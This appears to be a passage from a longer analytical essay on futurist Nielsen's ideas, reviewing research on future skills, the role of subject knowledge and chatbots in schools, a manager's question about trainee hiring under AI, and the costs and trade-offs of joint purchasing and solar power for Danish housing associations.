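The episode is undated, but the host introduces Nielsen as coming from Future Navigator, whereas her 2020 biography lists her under Universal Futurist. The interview is therefore probably from 2020 or earlier, before pupils had chatbots that could write their essays. The venue doesn't narrow the date much, because the festival took place more than once. UC Knowledge's *Danmarks Læringsfestival 2019* dates one festival to 6 and 7 March 2018.

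### How researchers make lists of future skills

Many lists of future skills rest on the host's premise that workplaces will want other competences. Albæk (2018), an economist at the Danish research centre VIVE, reviewed eight studies of the skills people will need for the Ministry of Higher Education and Science. Cognitive skills, social skills and problem-solving each appear in seven of the eight studies, communication in four, and IT skills in only three.

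The agreement among seven of the eight studies is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the studies are not independent of each other. Six of them start from O*NET, an American government database that describes what people do in each occupation, based on expert assessments and surveys of workers. The researchers then add their own judgement of what computers can't do, or a projection of which occupations will grow. Albæk also had to interpret some of the lists. One list doesn't mention cognitive skills, but he counted it because it includes originality, which seems to require them.

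Other lists come from asking employers. For its 2016 report, the World Economic Forum sent a questionnaire to 2,450 large companies and got 371 replies. Of these, 52% expected demand for cognitive skills to grow by 2020, compared with 37% for social skills and 31% for physical skills. The Forum's 2015 report lists 16 skills, including curiosity, cooperation and creativity, which makes it the closest to Nielsen's interests. Albæk found no explanation in it of how the skills were chosen.

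All eight studies date from 2013 to 2017, and their age matters most for lists of what machines can't do. McKinsey's list of skills that are hard to replace is much less convincing now because it included logical problem-solving and creativity. Lists of occupations expected to disappear are at least as risky for schools to plan by. Løntoft describes a 2014 analysis in which two Danish union organisations and the think tank Kraka judged 730,000 Danish jobs to be under threat. Their examples included bicycle mechanics and disability helpers, though they also expected care work to be among the least affected. A school that followed this analysis would have steered pupils away from repair work, but ten years later Nielsen told housing associations that demand for it was huge.

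A machine's ability to do something is not a good reason to stop teaching it. Albæk discusses an OECD report in which 11 computer experts judged whether computers could soon answer questions from a test of adult reading and arithmetic. They estimated that computers could nearly match the level of 62% of the workers who used these skills daily. Albæk is unsure what schools should conclude from this, but he points out that computers have long been able to add two and two, and people still find it useful to know the answer.

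Knud Illeris, a professor emeritus of lifelong learning whom Løntoft interviewed, rejects planning education around forecasts. He says we can know only that there will be change and that it will probably be large. He thinks schools should give pupils experiences of learning that make them able and willing to keep learning all their lives. His view undermines the host's reasoning in the podcast, but it fits rather well with Nielsen's advice to meet the world with an open mind, because that advice doesn't require knowing what is coming.

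Head teachers can learn from the lists that employers want cooperation, but the literature Albæk reviewed contains almost nothing on how schools can teach social skills. The one useful result he mentions is that programmes for disadvantaged children below school age seem to help them as adults partly by improving their social skills.

### Do general skills need subject knowledge?

A common objection to teaching future skills is that skills such as critical thinking and creativity depend on knowledge of the subject. Suppose a pupil asks a chatbot why Denmark went to war in 1864, and the answer leaves out the constitution of November 1863, which tied Schleswig more closely to Denmark. A course in critical thinking can teach the pupil to ask whether anything is missing, but the pupil needs to have learned some history to say what it is.

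Anya Eskildsen, head of the Danish business college Niels Brock, makes the same point in *After AI*, a 2026 article from CBS Executive Education. She says that people without knowledge and critical thinking can neither ask AI the right questions nor evaluate its answers. AI has therefore made the objection stronger. Gaps in pupils' knowledge used to show in the essays they wrote themselves, but a fluent AI-written essay can now hide them.

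Illeris says research on learning shows that subject knowledge and personal development work best together and that each suffers without the other, so nobody has to choose between them. He objects to teaching subjects for the sake of marks and tests. Students told him that they pretended to know more than they did, avoided asking stupid questions and chose advanced subjects in which they could get good marks. Nielsen's habit of answering "interesting" to whatever annoys her could help if it gets confused pupils to ask those questions, but they would still need to be taught subjects.

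In Albæk's review, Finnish pupils scored higher than Danish ones on measures of creativity, critical thinking and curiosity, and also in reading and mathematics. This comparison of only two countries shows that schools can achieve both, but not that one leads to the other. The review's evidence from the American labour market is better. Employment grew strongly in occupations that require a lot of both mathematics and social skills, and fell in those that require a lot of mathematics but few social skills. People who are good at both also earn more than the two skills would bring them separately.

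A school that wants more curiosity and cooperation should probably teach them in history and physics lessons rather than move two hours a week from history to a new subject called "future skills". Pupils who check a chatbot's account of the war of 1864 against their textbook and two letters from soldiers would practise much the same skills while learning about the war.

There is more disagreement about whether chatbots belong in the classroom at all. Eskildsen wants to keep AI out, as many schools have done with mobile phones, so that pupils can practise thinking and learn from their mistakes. Nima Sophia Tisdall, an investor interviewed in the same article, thinks young people need to understand how AI works. The article supports Eskildsen's worry with an English survey in which two out of three teachers thought pupils were getting worse at thinking critically and creatively. Teachers see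 a lot of pupils, but the survey only recorded their impressions and doesn't show that AI is the cause.

A school could go some way towards both. Pupils could write their own account of 1864 without AI before they check the chatbot's.

### A question for managers

Nielsen's work with companies is poorly documented. Future Navigator has a page for participants in one of her workshops, with slides from February 2016. The participants had looked for trends "with particular focus on the 'game changers'", and the page describes the future as something "we create together". It doesn't name the client, list the trends they found or mention anything they did differently afterwards.

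Praise from clients doesn't help either. The page for Future Navigator's keynote *The New Rules of The Game* quotes someone who found it "truly great". The same testimonial appears on the page for another of its keynotes, *Navigate the Future*, so it is unclear which audience it came from.

At a September 2024 conference held by IDA, the Danish engineers' association, Nielsen invited members to explore "the work life of the future", according to IDA (2024). IDA assigned the lecture on AI trends and what they mean for working life to David Guldager, a technology expert, which seems sensible given Nielsen's background.

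The most useful thing Nielsen offers managers is probably the question in her 2014 biography about what the future organisation will be happy that the present one invested in. The following invented example, which is not Nielsen's, applies the question to a decision about AI. An insurance company has 20 claims handlers. Two leave every year and two trainees replace them. The trainees start with simple claims, such as stolen bicycles, and need four years before they can judge difficult ones. In 2027 the company buys an AI system that settles the simple claims, and the manager considers hiring no more trainees, which would save about 900,000 kroner in the first year.

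The manager now imagines the company in 2032. Ten of the 20 handlers have left, and a trainee who starts that year won't be ready for difficult claims until 2036. The company will wish it had kept training people if AI still can't judge those claims, but will be glad it saved the money if AI can. The manager still needs a forecast, but now knows it should be about whether AI will be able to judge difficult claims. A manager who doesn't know could hire one trainee a year instead of two and have the trainees learn by checking the AI's decisions. That would be somewhat wasteful if AI learns to judge difficult claims and somewhat inadequate if it doesn't, but not disastrous in either case.

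But the question favours spending. People in the future organisation would benefit from the investment without paying for it, so they would welcome almost anything, including a nicer canteen. Managers should also ask what the company would have to give up, and whether people in the future organisation would still choose the investment knowing that.

It also ignores what other companies do. One insurer could perhaps save the 900,000 kroner and hire experienced people from competitors in 2032, but if all insurers do the same, there will be nobody to hire. In CBS Executive Education's article, Tisdall worries that entry-level jobs will disappear, and the Danish central bank's finding that firms which adopt AI hire fewer young people gives some support to her concern. An agreement between insurers on a number of trainee places would do more to protect these jobs than one manager acting alone.

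### The unused power of housing associations

Nielsen recommends that the housing associations act together. On a 2024 slide, she describes a move from "We actually have a lot of power but don't use it" to organised associations that use their power together. She expects a revival of purchasing associations, and she expects local energy to be one of the next big things the associations create. Her example is *We the Power*, a film by Patagonia about community-owned energy.

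She is right that the sector is large. It has 600,000 homes and close to a million residents, or about one Dane in six, according to KL (2025), the association of Danish municipalities. If the associations bought a refrigerator for every home at 6,000 kroner each and replaced them every ten years, they would buy 60,000 a year, and a 10% discount would save them 36 million kroner a year. A manufacturer would certainly be willing to negotiate over an order that large. But the saving comes to only 60 kroner per home per year, so few tenants would notice it, and each association would have to accept a refrigerator that someone else had chosen. The associations would gain bargaining power partly by giving up local choice, which is awkward in a sector where residents elect the boards.

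Nielsen's slides don't address that trade-off, what joint projects cost, who is responsible for them or how to tell whether they have worked. She may have covered some of this aloud, and a keynote can't include a budget for every association, but a board inspired by the talk would still have to work these things out.

Cost can decide whether local energy is a good idea. In another invented example, an association with 500 homes borrows 4 million kroner for solar panels, at 3% interest over 20 years. The loan costs each home about 540 kroner a year. If the panels save each household 600 kroner a year on electricity, it gains 60 kroner. If electricity becomes a fifth cheaper, the saving falls to 480 kroner and the household loses 60. Maintenance would reduce the gain and increase the loss. Nielsen wants rules under which everyone can win without anyone losing, but here somebody has to bear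 the risk that the price of electricity falls.

That risk matters more to these tenants than to most people. In *Bæredygtige fællesskaber*, a workshop at BL's conference for housing boards, Hansen and Larsen (2024) put cheap homes first among the sector's social responsibilities. A project that is good for the climate but raises the rent would conflict with that. The association could get a supplier to guarantee a price, but it would then have to share the gain in good years.

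Unclear responsibility is already a problem in everyday operations. Slides from BL (2024) list energy use and purchasing agreements among the topics that came out of the same conference, where Nielsen probably spoke. The slides also include questions for participants about how well the formal division of responsibility matches practice in their own organisation, and a scale from 1 to 5 for rating any confusion about who is wearing which cap (*kasketforvirring*). If one association already has trouble with this, a purchasing group of 20 needs to agree in writing on who negotiates, who signs, and who pays when a delivery fails.

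A project also needs a measure of success before it starts. Nielsen says people should "experience and feel" that their efforts make a difference. That helps keep volunteers, but it doesn't show whether solar panels are a good investment, since people can feel proud of a project that loses money. Two years after installation, the board could compare what households with panels pay for electricity and the loan combined with what similar homes without panels pay for electricity. For a purchasing group, it could compare the group's prices with the best offer a single association could get, then subtract from any savings the value of the hours staff and volunteers spend negotiating.
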